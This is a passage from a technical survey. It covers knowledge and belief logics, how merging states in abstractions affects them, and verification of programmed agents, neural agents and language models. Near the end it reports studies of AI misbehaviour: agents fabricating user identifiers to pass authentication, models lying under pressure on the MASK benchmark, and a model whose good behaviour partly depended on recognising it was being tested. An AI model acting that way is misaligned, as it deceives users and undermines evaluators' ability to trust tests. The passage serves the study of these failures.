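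An office that processes at most a hundred orders at a time can meet the limit, however many orders it receives in total. An agent that logs every order number exceeds it, so the result does not generally cover perfect recall. The robot with unlimited distances is bounded, because a state contains only a distance and a reading. But it is not uniform, because its readings must lie within 1 of the distance, and renaming the numbers would break that relationship.

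## Belief, stored belief and degrees of belief

An agent can act on something false, even though it cannot know it. Suppose the robot's designer assumes that the distance sensor is exact and lowers the reading at which the robot goes to 3. If the obstacle is at distance 2 and the sensor reads 3, the robot goes. It does not know that d ≥ 3, but in some sense it believes it. There are at least three ways to make that sense precise, and merging states affects each differently.

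### Three definitions of belief

One definition of belief keeps the truth condition for K but lets the agent disregard some situations. For each local state of agent i, the model specifies a non-empty set of plausible states among the reachable states where i has that local state. Bᵢφ, "agent i believes φ", is true at g if and only if φ is true at every state that is plausible for i at g. The plausible states need not include g. If the designer's assumption about the sensor determines what is plausible, the only plausible distance at a reading of 3 is 3, so B(d ≥ 3) is true at that reading wherever the obstacle really is.

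In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella explain how the KD45 laws, which govern this kind of belief, differ from the S5 laws of knowledge. KD45 replaces the law that the agent knows only truths with a weaker one, that the agent never believes a contradiction, which holds because there is always at least one plausible state. The agent still believes that it has the beliefs it has, and that it lacks the ones it lacks, because the plausible states depend only on its local state. It also believes that all its beliefs are true, because in every plausible state, that state is itself among the plausible ones. The robot therefore cannot discover its mistake by examining its own beliefs.

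The specification AG(go → K(d ≥ 3)) guarantees that the robot never goes when the obstacle is at 2. Replacing K with B removes this guarantee, and the robot with the lowered threshold satisfies the resulting formula, AG(go → B(d ≥ 3)).

Programmers often use "belief" more concretely, to mean an item in the agent's memory. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent keeps a record of its beliefs, goals and current intentions, and chooses its actions from plans whose conditions refer to this record. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) checks such programs against formulas with a belief operator. The operator applies only to simple facts, such as "thruster x is broken", and is true if the program can derive the fact from its stored beliefs using the inference rules of its programming language. Its truth does not depend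 on other possible situations. We can write this operator as stored(f) to distinguish it from B. It need not obey any of the KD45 laws, and a carelessly written program can store both "clear" and "blocked" without detecting the conflict.

The remaining definition uses probability. As in Zamir and Moses's work, the agent's degree of belief in φ is the probability of φ given the agent's local state, and the agent believes φ if that probability reaches some threshold. Suppose all ten distances are equally likely, and at each distance all possible readings are equally likely. At a reading of 3, the obstacle is equally likely to be at 2, 3 or 4, so the robot's degree of belief in d ≥ 3 is 2/3.

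Beliefs defined by a probability threshold can be inconsistent when taken together. Before the first reading, the probability that the obstacle is at any given distance is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot therefore believes of each distance that the obstacle is not there, although it is certain that the obstacle is at one of them. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox.

| Notion | Does the robot have it about d ≥ 3 at a reading of 3? | Can it be false? | Does it include all consequences? |
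|---|---|---|---|
| knowledge | no | no | yes |
| belief based on plausible states | yes, if only an exact reading is plausible | yes | yes |
| stored belief | if the program has stored it | yes | only those the program derives |
| threshold belief | yes at a threshold of 0.6, no at 0.9 | yes, below a threshold of 1 | those of each single belief, but not of several together |

### What an agent knows but cannot work out

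The truth condition for K implies that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, however hard the consequence is to derive. This problem, called logical omniscience, also arises for B.

Suppose the environment picks two prime numbers and broadcasts only their product. An agent that hears 8,633 can find by trial and error that this is 89 × 97. If each prime has 300 digits, the agent still knows both by the definition. A number factors into primes in only one way, so the same two primes occur in every reachable state where the agent has heard this product. But no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a practical amount of time. The requirement that the agent never know the primes is therefore false, even though the secret is safe in practice.

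Assuming omniscience can also mislead a designer who wants an agent to act on its knowledge. Halpern and Pucella cite Moses and Tuttle (1988), who showed that processors in a distributed system may need knowledge to perform optimally that they cannot compute in polynomial time unless P = NP.

Fagin and Halpern replied in the late 1980s by adding a list of the formulas the agent is aware of. The agent knows φ explicitly if φ is on the list and true in all the situations the agent considers possible. A modeller can leave statements about the 300-digit primes off the list, so that the agent does not know them explicitly. However, the modeller must decide what goes on the list, and the definition does not require that choice to reflect what the agent could compute.

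Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994) use an algorithm instead of a list. The algorithm takes φ and the agent's local state and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and the agent knows φ if the answer is "Yes". The algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only when Kφ is true in the usual sense and "No" only when Kφ is false. For example, a sound algorithm could try every divisor up to a million and return "?" if it finds none. It would find the factors of 8,633 but not those of the 600-digit number. A proof of privacy based on this algorithm does not apply to an adversary with a better one, so a security analysis has to cover every algorithm that an adversary could feasibly run.

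Halpern and Pucella show that for any finite set of formulas, there is an awareness model and an algorithmic model in which the agent knows exactly the formulas in that set. A drawback of both approaches is therefore that no law specific to knowledge holds in all their models. For awareness, the result relies on models in which the agent considers no situation possible. If the agent must consider at least one situation possible, it cannot know two formulas that contradict each other.

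A BDI agent's stored beliefs fit the algorithmic definition, with the program's inference rules as the algorithm. Whether the algorithm is sound depends on how facts get into the agent's memory. If the robot stores "clear" only at readings of 4 or more, it stores "clear" only when it knows that d ≥ 3. The agent's local state determines what it has stored, just as it determines whether the robot goes, so by the earlier argument about actions, AG(stored(clear) → d ≥ 3) holds in exactly the same systems as AG(stored(clear) → K(d ≥ 3)). If a belief is true in every reachable state where the agent stores it, the agent knows it in those states.

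### Which beliefs survive merging

For belief based on plausible states, a simulation has to meet an additional condition:

- *Plausibility*: if g matches g′ and s is plausible for agent i at g, then some s′ that matches s is plausible for agent i at g′.

The step for K in the proof of the ACTLK theorem then also works for B, with "plausible" in place of "indistinguishable". A formula with neither K nor B under a negation is true of the concrete system if it is true of the abstract one. To meet the condition, a quotient must make an abstract state plausible if any of the merged local states makes some concrete state in it plausible.

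An abstraction that keeps only the most typical plausible state can make a specification true that is false in the concrete system. Suppose the abstraction groups distances into near (d < 3) and far (d ≥ 3), and groups the readings 0 to 3 as "low". If the robot takes its sensor to be exact, readings of 0, 1 and 2 make a near obstacle plausible, and a reading of 3 makes a far one plausible. If an engineer drops the far state because only one of the four readings supports it, AG(low → B(d < 3)) is true in the abstract system. It is false in the concrete system, where a robot with a reading of 3 believes that d ≥ 3. The condition on indistinguishability does not exclude this abstraction, because dropping the far state changes only which states are plausible.

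Even a correct abstraction does not guarantee that the beliefs it preserves are true. If the engineer merges the readings into 0 to 2 and 3 to 9, the robot with the lowered threshold satisfies AG(go → B(d ≥ 3)) in both the quotient and the concrete system, but in both it can also go when the obstacle is at 2. Requirements that an agent *not* believe something have the same problem as ignorance requirements, because merging can remove a belief by adding plausible states.

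Stored belief is simpler because stored(f) depends only on the agent's local state, so we can treat it as an atomic fact. If it has the same truth value in all the states merged together, the abstraction preserves both it and its negation. AG ¬stored(b = 1) then carries over from the quotient to the concrete system, unlike AG ¬K(b = 1). If the engineer merges the values of the memory cell m, stored(b = 1) differs between merged states and the quotient loses it. The engineer then cannot check the formula there, but does not get a wrong answer.

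However, a proof that the robot never stores a secret does not show that it never knows the secret, because an empty memory cell can also reveal it.

Merging readings can hide a violation of a threshold-belief requirement, even when the requirement contains no negated belief. Suppose a robot receives one of two equally likely readings, and the probability that the way is clear is 0.97 given the first and 0.85 given the second. The specification allows the robot to go only if its degree of belief in "clear" is at least 0.9, but the robot goes at both readings, so the concrete system violates the specification at the second. If the engineer merges the readings, the robot's degree of belief is (0.97 + 0.85)/2 = 0.91, and the merged system satisfies the specification.

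Adding states to a class can raise a degree of belief even if none of them are spurious, because a probability is an average over the class. Knowledge can only become harder to attain as the class grows, since Kφ requires φ to hold throughout it. The robot that goes at a reading of 3 also shows this effect. At a reading of 3 alone, its degree of belief in d ≥ 3 is 2/3. With readings 3 to 9 merged, it is 20/21, or about 0.95, because an obstacle at 2 produces only one in 21 of these readings.

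A requirement that a degree of belief stay below 0.9 can also appear to hold when it doesn't. For example, 0.97 violates it, but 0.97 and 0.79 average to 0.88. A threshold of 1 is safe for requirements that an agent believe something, because probabilities average to 1 only if they are all 1.

An engineer can repair the check by replacing the average with a lower bound. For each abstract local state L, let low(L) be a number no greater than the probability of φ given any concrete local state in L. Suppose that low(L) ≥ 0.9 whenever the robot goes. If the robot goes in a reachable concrete state where its local state is l, then the probability of φ given l is at least low([l]), and so at least 0.9. For the two readings, the largest possible lower bound is 0.85, so the check correctly fails.

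Adding an upper bound, high(L), gives a three-valued answer. The threshold belief is true at L if low(L) ≥ 0.9, false if high(L) < 0.9, and undefined otherwise. For the merged readings, the best bounds are 0.85 and 0.97, so the answer is undefined and the engineer has to split the class.

Bayes' rule gives such bounds without a separate calculation for each reading. Suppose the obstacle is near with probability q before any reading arrives. Suppose also that each reading in the class has a probability of at most a when the obstacle is near and at least b when it is far. Given any of these readings, the probability that the obstacle is far is then at least

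b(1 − q) / (b(1 − q) + aq).

With q = 0.3, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, this is about 0.96, which is enough for a threshold of 0.9.

If only the average is available, a high value still gives some assurance. A merged degree of belief of 0.99 means that the concrete degree is at least 0.9 on at least 90% of occasions, by the same reasoning as in Zamir and Moses's limit on acting on weak belief.

### Verifying agents that act on stored beliefs

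Dennis and colleagues verify what an agent believes and chooses. They replace the requirement that nothing bad ever happens with the requirement that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening, and point out that the resulting guarantees cover the system's decisions but not its external effects. They also describe the new requirement as the agent never believing that something bad happens. For stored beliefs, this second version is weaker, because an agent that stores no beliefs would meet it.

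Dennis and colleagues' model checker, Agent Java Pathfinder (AJPF), runs the agent's actual program on every combination of a chosen set of inputs. To draw conclusions about the world, they add explicit assumptions. In one example, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person buried in rubble. They verify that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. Assuming that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person does not move, they conclude that the robot finds the person.

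They also checked a program for controlling satellites that its developers had already tested in simulation and on physical hardware. Model checking revealed cases the tests had missed, such as a thruster that reports a fault again after a successful repair. Dennis and colleagues added plans to handle these cases. A typical check in which no thruster could fail covered 33 states and took 10 seconds, while one in which any of three thrusters could fail covered 16,609 states and took 79 minutes.

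In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) applied the method to vehicles that follow a leader in a column. A vehicle must not start changing lanes to join the column until the leader has agreed. They verified that if the vehicle never believes it has received the leader's agreement, it never starts the lane change. The check took around 12 hours. Their formal model describes belief with a KD45 relation, but AJPF checks the beliefs stored by the code that controls the vehicle.

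Their environment model allows every behaviour of the real environment and more, for instance by ignoring time limits on messages. They prove that the agent's properties carry over from this model to the real system. The properties contain negated beliefs, but these don't invalidate the proof because the beliefs are stored. The same argument would fail if K appeared under a negation.

AJPF was too slow to check several vehicles together, so Kamali and colleagues built a separate model of a leader and three followers by hand and checked it with Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. Each check took less than three seconds. One showed that when a vehicle receives the leader's agreement, its neighbour has already opened a gap. Together with the AJPF result, this means that a vehicle starts to change lanes only if there is a gap, provided that its stored belief comes from a genuine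 message and the hand-built model matches the code. The code omitted procedures for communication delays because adding them made the state space too large for AJPF to verify any property.

In *Safe-ROS*, a more recent case that closely resembles the running example, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) add a BDI agent to a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The agent must stop the robot immediately when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. Benjumea and colleagues report verifying the agent and its connection to the rest of the robot, and testing the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory. Their guarantee does not cover sensor processing. If the laser scanner misses an obstacle, the agent does not come to believe anything is too close, so it lets the robot drive on without violating the requirement.

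*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example property that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. A program could satisfy this property by storing the belief before the robot has moved, so a designer must also specify when the program may store it.

### Proving that it is safe to act on a belief

*Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Martins, Platzer and Leite, 2019) includes the connection between belief and fact in the proof itself. Its logic, d4L, uses separate variables for belief and fact. In the main example, alt is an aircraft's true altitude, and altₐ is the altitude pilot a perceives. The value of altₐ can differ between the situations the pilot considers possible. The pilot believes a formula if it is true in all of these situations.

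Flying changes alt but not altₐ, so a belief can become false without the pilot noticing. Only a learning operator changes beliefs. It runs a small program in every situation the pilot considers possible, and all the outcomes become the new possible situations. When the pilot reads the altimeter, the program first gives altₐ an arbitrary value, which erases earlier beliefs about the altitude, and then keeps only the values within ε of alt, where ε is the altimeter's maximum error.

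The pilot reads the altimeter, chooses whether to climb or descend, and flies for less than T seconds before reading it again. Altitudes are in thousands of feet, and the aircraft climbs or descends at 1,000 feet per second. The pilot descends only if B(altₐ > T + ε) is true. The proof that the aircraft stays above the ground when it descends has four steps:

1. After reading the altimeter, the pilot believes that altₐ is at most ε above alt.
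2. The pilot also believes that altₐ > T + ε, and therefore believes that alt > T.
3. The formula alt > T does not mention altₐ, so it has the same truth value in every situation the pilot considers possible and in reality. It is therefore true.
4. In less than T seconds, the aircraft descends by less than T, so it stays above the ground.

The margin ε has the same purpose as the difference between the robot's threshold of 4 and the distance of 3 that it needs to know about.

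In the published proof, the altimeter's error has only an upper limit, altₐ − alt < ε. Taken literally, this means the pilot also considers every lower altitude possible, including those below ground. The pilot then never believes that altₐ > T + ε, so the aircraft never descends and the proof is uninformative about descending. The argument still works if the error is limited in both directions, as in the description above and an earlier example in the same paper. With T = 1 and ε = 0.2, the aircraft can then descend whenever its true altitude is above 1,400 feet.

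Martins and colleagues prove that the rules of their calculus are sound. Because they reason with formulas instead of listing states, altitude can be any real number and nobody has to merge values. However, beliefs in d4L can only be about the world, not about other beliefs, and their aircraft example is very simple. The safety proof assumes that the altimeter's error never exceeds ε, so it would not cover accidents like the three they cite as motivation, in which sensor failures misled the pilots and 574 people died.

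## Whether the knowledge of a trained network can be verified

The agents discussed so far follow programs that people wrote, so an engineer can read what they store and when they act. A trained network computes its actions using thousands or billions of numerical weights that an optimisation procedure set. The truth condition for K still applies, because it depends only on which reachable states share a local state. But the engineer has to decide what counts as the network's local state, and different choices give different answers about what the network knows.

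### What counts as the local state

Suppose a trained network replaces the robot's rule for going and waiting. Its local state could be any of the following:

- the *input*, here the latest reading;
- the *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally from the input;
- the *context window*, which for a language model is the text it processes to produce the next word;
- the memory of the *scaffold*, the program around a language model that keeps notes for it and runs tools.

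The obstacle is at distance 3, and the sensor reads 2 and then 4. One unit in the network has activation 1 if the latest reading is at least 4, and 0 otherwise. A language model controlling the same robot would have both readings in its context, and its scaffold might keep a file with only the lowest reading so far.

| Local state | Contents | Distances still possible | K(d ≥ 3) | K(d = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
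| input | 4 | 3, 4, 5 | true | false |
| activation of the unit | 1 | 3 to 9 | true | false |
| context window | 2, 4 | 3 | true | true |
| scaffold's file | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | false | false |

If the local state is the input, the weights don't affect what this robot knows. At a reading of 4, a robot whose network has random weights knows that d ≥ 3, just as one with a well-trained network does, even if it waits at every reading.

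The activations do depend on the weights. The network computes them from the input, so equal inputs give equal activations. The activations therefore cannot give the network knowledge that the input does not, but they can give it less. For example, the unit in the table merges the readings into the low and high classes of the five-state quotient, which loses the fact that d is at most 5.

A whole layer of a large network has thousands of activations, and two different inputs will rarely produce exactly the same ones. Under the truth condition for K, any difference in activations makes two local states distinct, so the network knows almost everything that its input determines. An engineer can round the activations or group similar ones together, but this merges local states and can hide knowledge that the exact activations provide.

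A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so they do not help distinguish one conversation from another. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a standard model starts each conversation without any memory of earlier ones. Its context therefore works like perfect recall of the current conversation until old text drops out. If the scaffold can retrieve that text from a file, an engineer checking an ignorance requirement should count the file as part of the local state, because the safest check assumes the most memory the agent could have.

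### Correlation or a representation in use

Stanley Rosenschein's 1980s theory of situated automata treats a machine's knowledge as a correlation between its internal state and the world. A machine in a given state carries the information that φ if φ is true whenever the machine is in that state. This is the truth condition for the knowledge operator K, so the theory applies to a network as easily as to a robot that stores one digit.

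Herrmann and Levinstein require more than correlation before they attribute beliefs to a language model. They look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and whose marks the model uses to compute its output. Suppose one unit in the robot's network copies the reading, but all its outgoing weights are zero. The unit carries information about the distance in Rosenschein's sense, but changing its value would never change what the robot does.

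The correlation matters for privacy because anyone who can read the unit learns something about the distance. An engineer who wants to predict the robot's behaviour needs to know which information the network uses. Comparing activations with facts can reveal a correlation, but to show that the network uses an activation, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

### What a proof needs

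A proof about a network's knowledge needs a model of which observations each state of the world can produce, and bounds on the network's output for all of those observations. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, provide a framework for both. At time t, the environment is in state xₜ and the agent receives the observation oₜ = o(xₜ). The network then computes

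r(oₜ, hₜ) = (aₜ, hₜ₊₁),

where aₜ is the agent's action and hₜ is its hidden state, the part of the network that serves as memory. The environment may move to any state that its transition relation allows after this action. For the robot, xₜ contains the distance and the reading, and o returns only the reading. The transition relation keeps the distance fixed and allows any new reading within 1 of it. The natural local state is the pair (oₜ, hₜ).

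To see how the bounds work, let distances and readings be real numbers from 0 to 10, and give the network two internal units,

u = max(0, r − 2) and v = max(0, r − 3).

The robot goes if 2v − u > 0. For a reading r of 3 or more, 2v − u equals r − 4, and for lower readings it is never positive. So the robot goes exactly when r > 4. If the obstacle is closer than 3, the reading is below 4, so the robot waits.

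A verifier cannot test infinitely many readings one by one, so it calculates with ranges. For readings between 0 and 4, u lies between 0 and 2, and v between 0 and 1. If the verifier treats these ranges as independent, 2v − u could be as high as 2, and it cannot rule out that the robot goes. But 2v − u equals 2 only when v = 1 and u = 0, and no reading produces both values. This impossible combination causes a false alarm, just as a spurious state does. Splitting the range of readings at 3 removes the false alarm. Below 3, v is 0, so 2v − u is at most 0. From 3 to 4, 2v − u equals r − 4, which is also at most 0.

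Hosseini and colleagues combine a fast method, which carries such ranges through the network and from one time step to the next, with a slower, exact one. The exact method describes the network by linear inequalities, with extra variables that indicate which units are on, and passes them to an optimisation solver. The ranges from the fast method fix the values of some of these variables in advance. The approach works only if linear inequalities can describe the network and the environment piece by piece, at least approximately.

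A proof of AG(go → d ≥ 3) for such a network also proves AG(go → K(d ≥ 3)), because the local state determines the action. The verifier can therefore establish the second formula without an operator for K, as long as the environment's state records whether the robot went, since specifications in this framework refer to the environment.

Ignorance requirements do not reduce to action requirements in this way. To prove AG ¬K(b = 1), a verifier must show that every local state reachable with b = 1 is also reachable with b = 0 in some other run. A solver that searches for a single bad run cannot establish this directly. Overly wide ranges can also make the network seem ignorant, as spurious states do.

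The observation model can also be hard to write down. A bound on the sensor's error is enough for the robot, but if the network reads camera images, the engineer has to specify which images an obstacle at distance 3 can produce. For a language model in open conversation, the engineer would have to specify which texts could appear in each state of the world, and no one has a realistic model of this kind.

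### Neural agents that researchers have verified

Hosseini and colleagues trace their method back to work by Akintunde and colleagues on networks that control agents. One earlier method covers several agents whose networks have no memory, and another covers a single agent with a recurrent network, which has memory. Both handle only formulas about a fixed number of steps. The second method "unrolls" the recurrent network into one copy per time step, and the result grows rapidly with the number of steps. Hosseini and Lomuscio later encoded the recurrent network directly and added a way to prove that a single agent stays safe forever.

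The 2025 method covers several agents with memory and every formula of linear temporal logic, including those with no time limit. Checking is decidable for a fixed number of steps but undecidable in general without a limit, so Hosseini and colleagues use procedures that may not give an answer. One procedure searches for an invariant, a set of states that includes all the initial states and that no step leaves. If every state in the set is safe, the system always stays safe. They tested the method on simulated tasks from Gymnasium and PettingZoo, two collections for training agents by trial and error. The method was faster than earlier ones in every case, by up to a factor of ten.

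*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) describes another study by Akintunde and colleagues (2020), in which agents use a network for perception and conventional rules for choosing actions. The specifications are in alternating-time temporal logic, which expresses what groups of agents can bring about.

None of these specification languages includes the knowledge operator K. The basic statements in the 2025 method are linear inequalities about the environment, though Hosseini and colleagues say that statements about the agents' hidden states would be easy to add. An engineer could then specify what an agent's memory contains, as with stored belief, but a formula about a single run still could not express what the agent knows.

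Research on agents built from language models shows the same gap. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour. Temporal logic is the formal basis of 13 of them, more than any other method. The review lists linear-time and branching-time logics, a logic for continuous signals and one for probabilities, none of which has a knowledge operator. A repeat of the review's search found 11 relevant studies that it had missed.

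The model checking methods in the review handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. One of them, AgentVerify, puts the language model into a finite-state machine as a component that may produce any output. A property proved this way holds for any weights, but the proof establishes nothing about the information in the network.

Dantas and colleagues give the example rule that an agent must not access data unless it is authenticated. If "authenticated" is an entry in the scaffold's memory, the scaffold always knows whether the entry is there, so adding K to the rule changes nothing. The entry can still be wrong. In a study by Sah and colleagues that the review covers, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks. An entry based on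 a made-up identifier would satisfy the rule even though the scaffold would not know who the user is.

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) verifies a record of the conversation instead of the network. A language model classifies each utterance as one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesising or revising. A conventional program then updates a map that shows which other claims each claim rests on and whether each one still stands. A new claim passes if it is in the map and everything it rests on, directly or indirectly, still stands.

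He and colleagues prove that the check gives the right answer about the map, in time proportional to the map's size. In one experiment, they gave language models a long list of facts in which later entries replaced many earlier ones, and asked for the current values. When the updates were supplied in structured form, the map raised accuracy on simple questions from 0.46–0.95, depending on the model, to 0.94–0.98. But a false observation passes the check unless someone has withdrawn it, and errors by the language model that classifies the utterances make the map less accurate. He and colleagues explain that they check a record because verifying the network itself is so hard. They cite a proof that deciding whether even a simplified kind of transformer (the architecture behind current language models) accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete.

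### Facts that are the same in every run

A developer may want a language model not to know how to make a certain toxin. Let "recipe" be the fact that a particular series of steps produces the toxin. The requirement AG ¬K(recipe) is false for every agent, because chemistry is the same in all runs and every agent knows what is true in all reachable states. Even a network with random weights and the robot that stores one digit violate it. No training method could meet the requirement, so it does not express what the developer wants.

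K becomes informative if the fact can vary between runs. Suppose a researcher puts an invented four-digit code into a model's training text. The runs now begin before training, with one initial state for each of the 10,000 codes, and the final weights are part of the local state. The other text and the random choices in training are the same in every run. If each code leads to different weights, the trained model knows the code. If the researcher removes the code from the text before training, the weights are the same for every code and the model does not know it.

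This also gives a strict standard for unlearning, in which developers try to remove information from a trained model. After unlearning, the model's weights should not depend on the code. Training a new model without the text meets this standard, but teaching the existing model to refuse questions about the code generally does not, because the weights can still differ from one code to another. The model then still knows the code in the sense of K, even if no one has a practical way to extract it, because the definition sets no limit on computation.

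For real chemistry, this approach would require training models on texts from worlds with different chemical laws. Developers instead ask the unlearned model questions about the removed subject and about other subjects. Its accuracy should fall to the level of guessing on the removed subject and stay the same on the others. Testers may also rephrase or translate the questions, try to get around refusals, or look for the answers in the model's activations.

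In a more demanding test, the testers train the model further on some of the removed facts and then ask it about others. If it can now answer correctly, and the answers do not follow from the new training data, its weights must still have contained the information. If it still cannot answer, the testers have shown only that their attempts failed. Another prompt or longer training might still recover the information.

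### When a model has the information but misses the answer

Logic puzzles specify every possible situation, so researchers can work out exactly what an agent in the puzzle knows and compare this with a language model's answer. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) does this with variants of the muddy children puzzle. The model plays one of ten agents and is asked whether it has a certain property, such as a muddy forehead, to which it can answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". A conventional program finds the correct answer by eliminating possible situations.

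Gabay and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,400 puzzles. When each agent could see all the others, most models did well, even when an unfamiliar story about gymnasts or a singing contest replaced the muddy children. When each agent could see only a random selection of the others, accuracy fell sharply for every model in the main analysis. Every prompt contained enough information to determine whether the answer was "Yes" or "No". So if we treat the prompt as the model's local state, the model knew the answer according to the definition of K, but often failed to work it out.

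### Probes for truth

A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict from a language model's activations whether the sentence the model is processing is true. K is of little help in interpreting the results. A sentence such as "Paris is in France" always has the same truth value, so the activations determine that value whenever different sentences give different activations. In terms of algorithmic knowledge, the probe is the algorithm, and because it is simple, its success shows that the truth value is easy to extract from the activations, not just present in them.

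Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating what a probe finds as a belief:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly correct on sentences about which the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic and does not change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model uses it to determine its output.

They see all of these as matters of degree and leave open whether any language model satisfies them.

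The studies they discuss, from 2022 to 2024, show why accuracy is not enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained a negation. In an earlier paper, Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences with "not". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they included some negated sentences in the training. The original probes had apparently detected a feature that happened to correlate with truth in the first set of sentences.

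Researchers can test a model's coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should not accept both that it is even and that it is odd. However, properties other than truth can be just as coherent. The property "most people in the West believe this", for example, agrees with truth on nearly all the settled questions that researchers can use for testing, but may differ from it on the questions where researchers most want to know what the model believes.

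The evidence on uniformity was also unfavourable, as Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false sentences could differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities. They also tested whether the model uses the supposed truth pattern, by changing it and measuring whether the model became more likely to call a true statement false. Such an experiment can show that the pattern affects the output on the sentences tested, but it does not give a bound for other sentences, as a proof would.

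### Measuring belief by asking

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure a model's beliefs without looking inside it. They define a belief as the answer the model gives when nothing pressures it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They also give it a task that creates an incentive to state something false, such as writing a press statement. If what it says in the task contradicts its belief, they count it as a lie.

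They tested 30 models. Among the ten whose results they list individually, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Answers that were neither honest nor lies were mostly evasive or came from models with no consistent belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are out of date.

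Another language model interpreted the answers. In a sample of 150 examples, its verdicts led to the same result as the researchers' hand labels 86.4% of the time. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing models than for deciding whether a particular statement was a lie.

MASK measures a model's belief in one context and its statement in another. These contexts are different local states, and the belief could change between them. Ren and colleagues reduce this risk by avoiding prompts that present new evidence. But a model that gave the same false answer to all the neutral questions would appear to believe it. For one of the benchmark's six types of example, the researchers do not ask about beliefs. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the instructions to the model already contain the relevant facts, so the context directly determines what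 counts as the model's belief.

### Reading and changing activations

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises a method for finding concepts that a model could put into words but has not written down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper, calls it the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, h, for every position in the text. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute the average

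J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

over 1,000 prompts and all positions t and t′ with t′ at or after t. It measures how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ typically affects the final layer, at the same position or later. Multiplying the activations by J_ℓ, and then applying the model's usual output step, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. High-scoring words are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce.

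The researchers also changed these patterns. When a Claude model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency as expected. This is stronger evidence that the model uses these patterns than a correlation between activations and facts would be. But the lens shows only single words, so "spider" might stand for a belief, a guess or an association. The method does not directly test Herrmann and Levinstein's other three criteria.

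The lens also misses much of what the network represents. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, replacing the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" made it say that the passage was in French, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The network therefore carried information about the language that this edit did not affect. According to Anthropic, the patterns the lens finds account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, so the network may still have a secret that does not appear in the lens.

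### Recognising a test

Anthropic also used the lens to see whether a model recognised that it was being tested. In a staged scenario that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to misbehave, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. The model behaved well, but it sometimes misbehaved when the researchers suppressed the patterns related to testing. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. But suppressing activations can put a network into a state that no input would produce, so the result does not show how often the model would misbehave in real use.

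The definition of K explains why it matters whether a model recognises a test. Let "test" be an atomic fact that is true in the runs evaluators set up and false in real use. If the model knows that it is in a test, its current local state never occurs in real use, so its behaviour in that state is not a sample of its behaviour in real use. If the same local state does occur in real use, the model behaves the same way there, apart from any randomness in choosing words. Evaluators therefore want ¬K(test) to hold throughout the test. This is an ignorance requirement, and it could appear true when it is false if evaluators look only at the words in the lens.

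When the local state is the context, the requirement is also very hard to meet, because a single sentence that would never occur in real use violates it. The test can still be informative if the model makes no use of that sentence. Evaluators can look for such use by removing the signs of a test from the prompt, or the corresponding patterns from the activations, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, something they removed affected the behaviour, but if it does not, the model may still be responding to a sign they overlooked.
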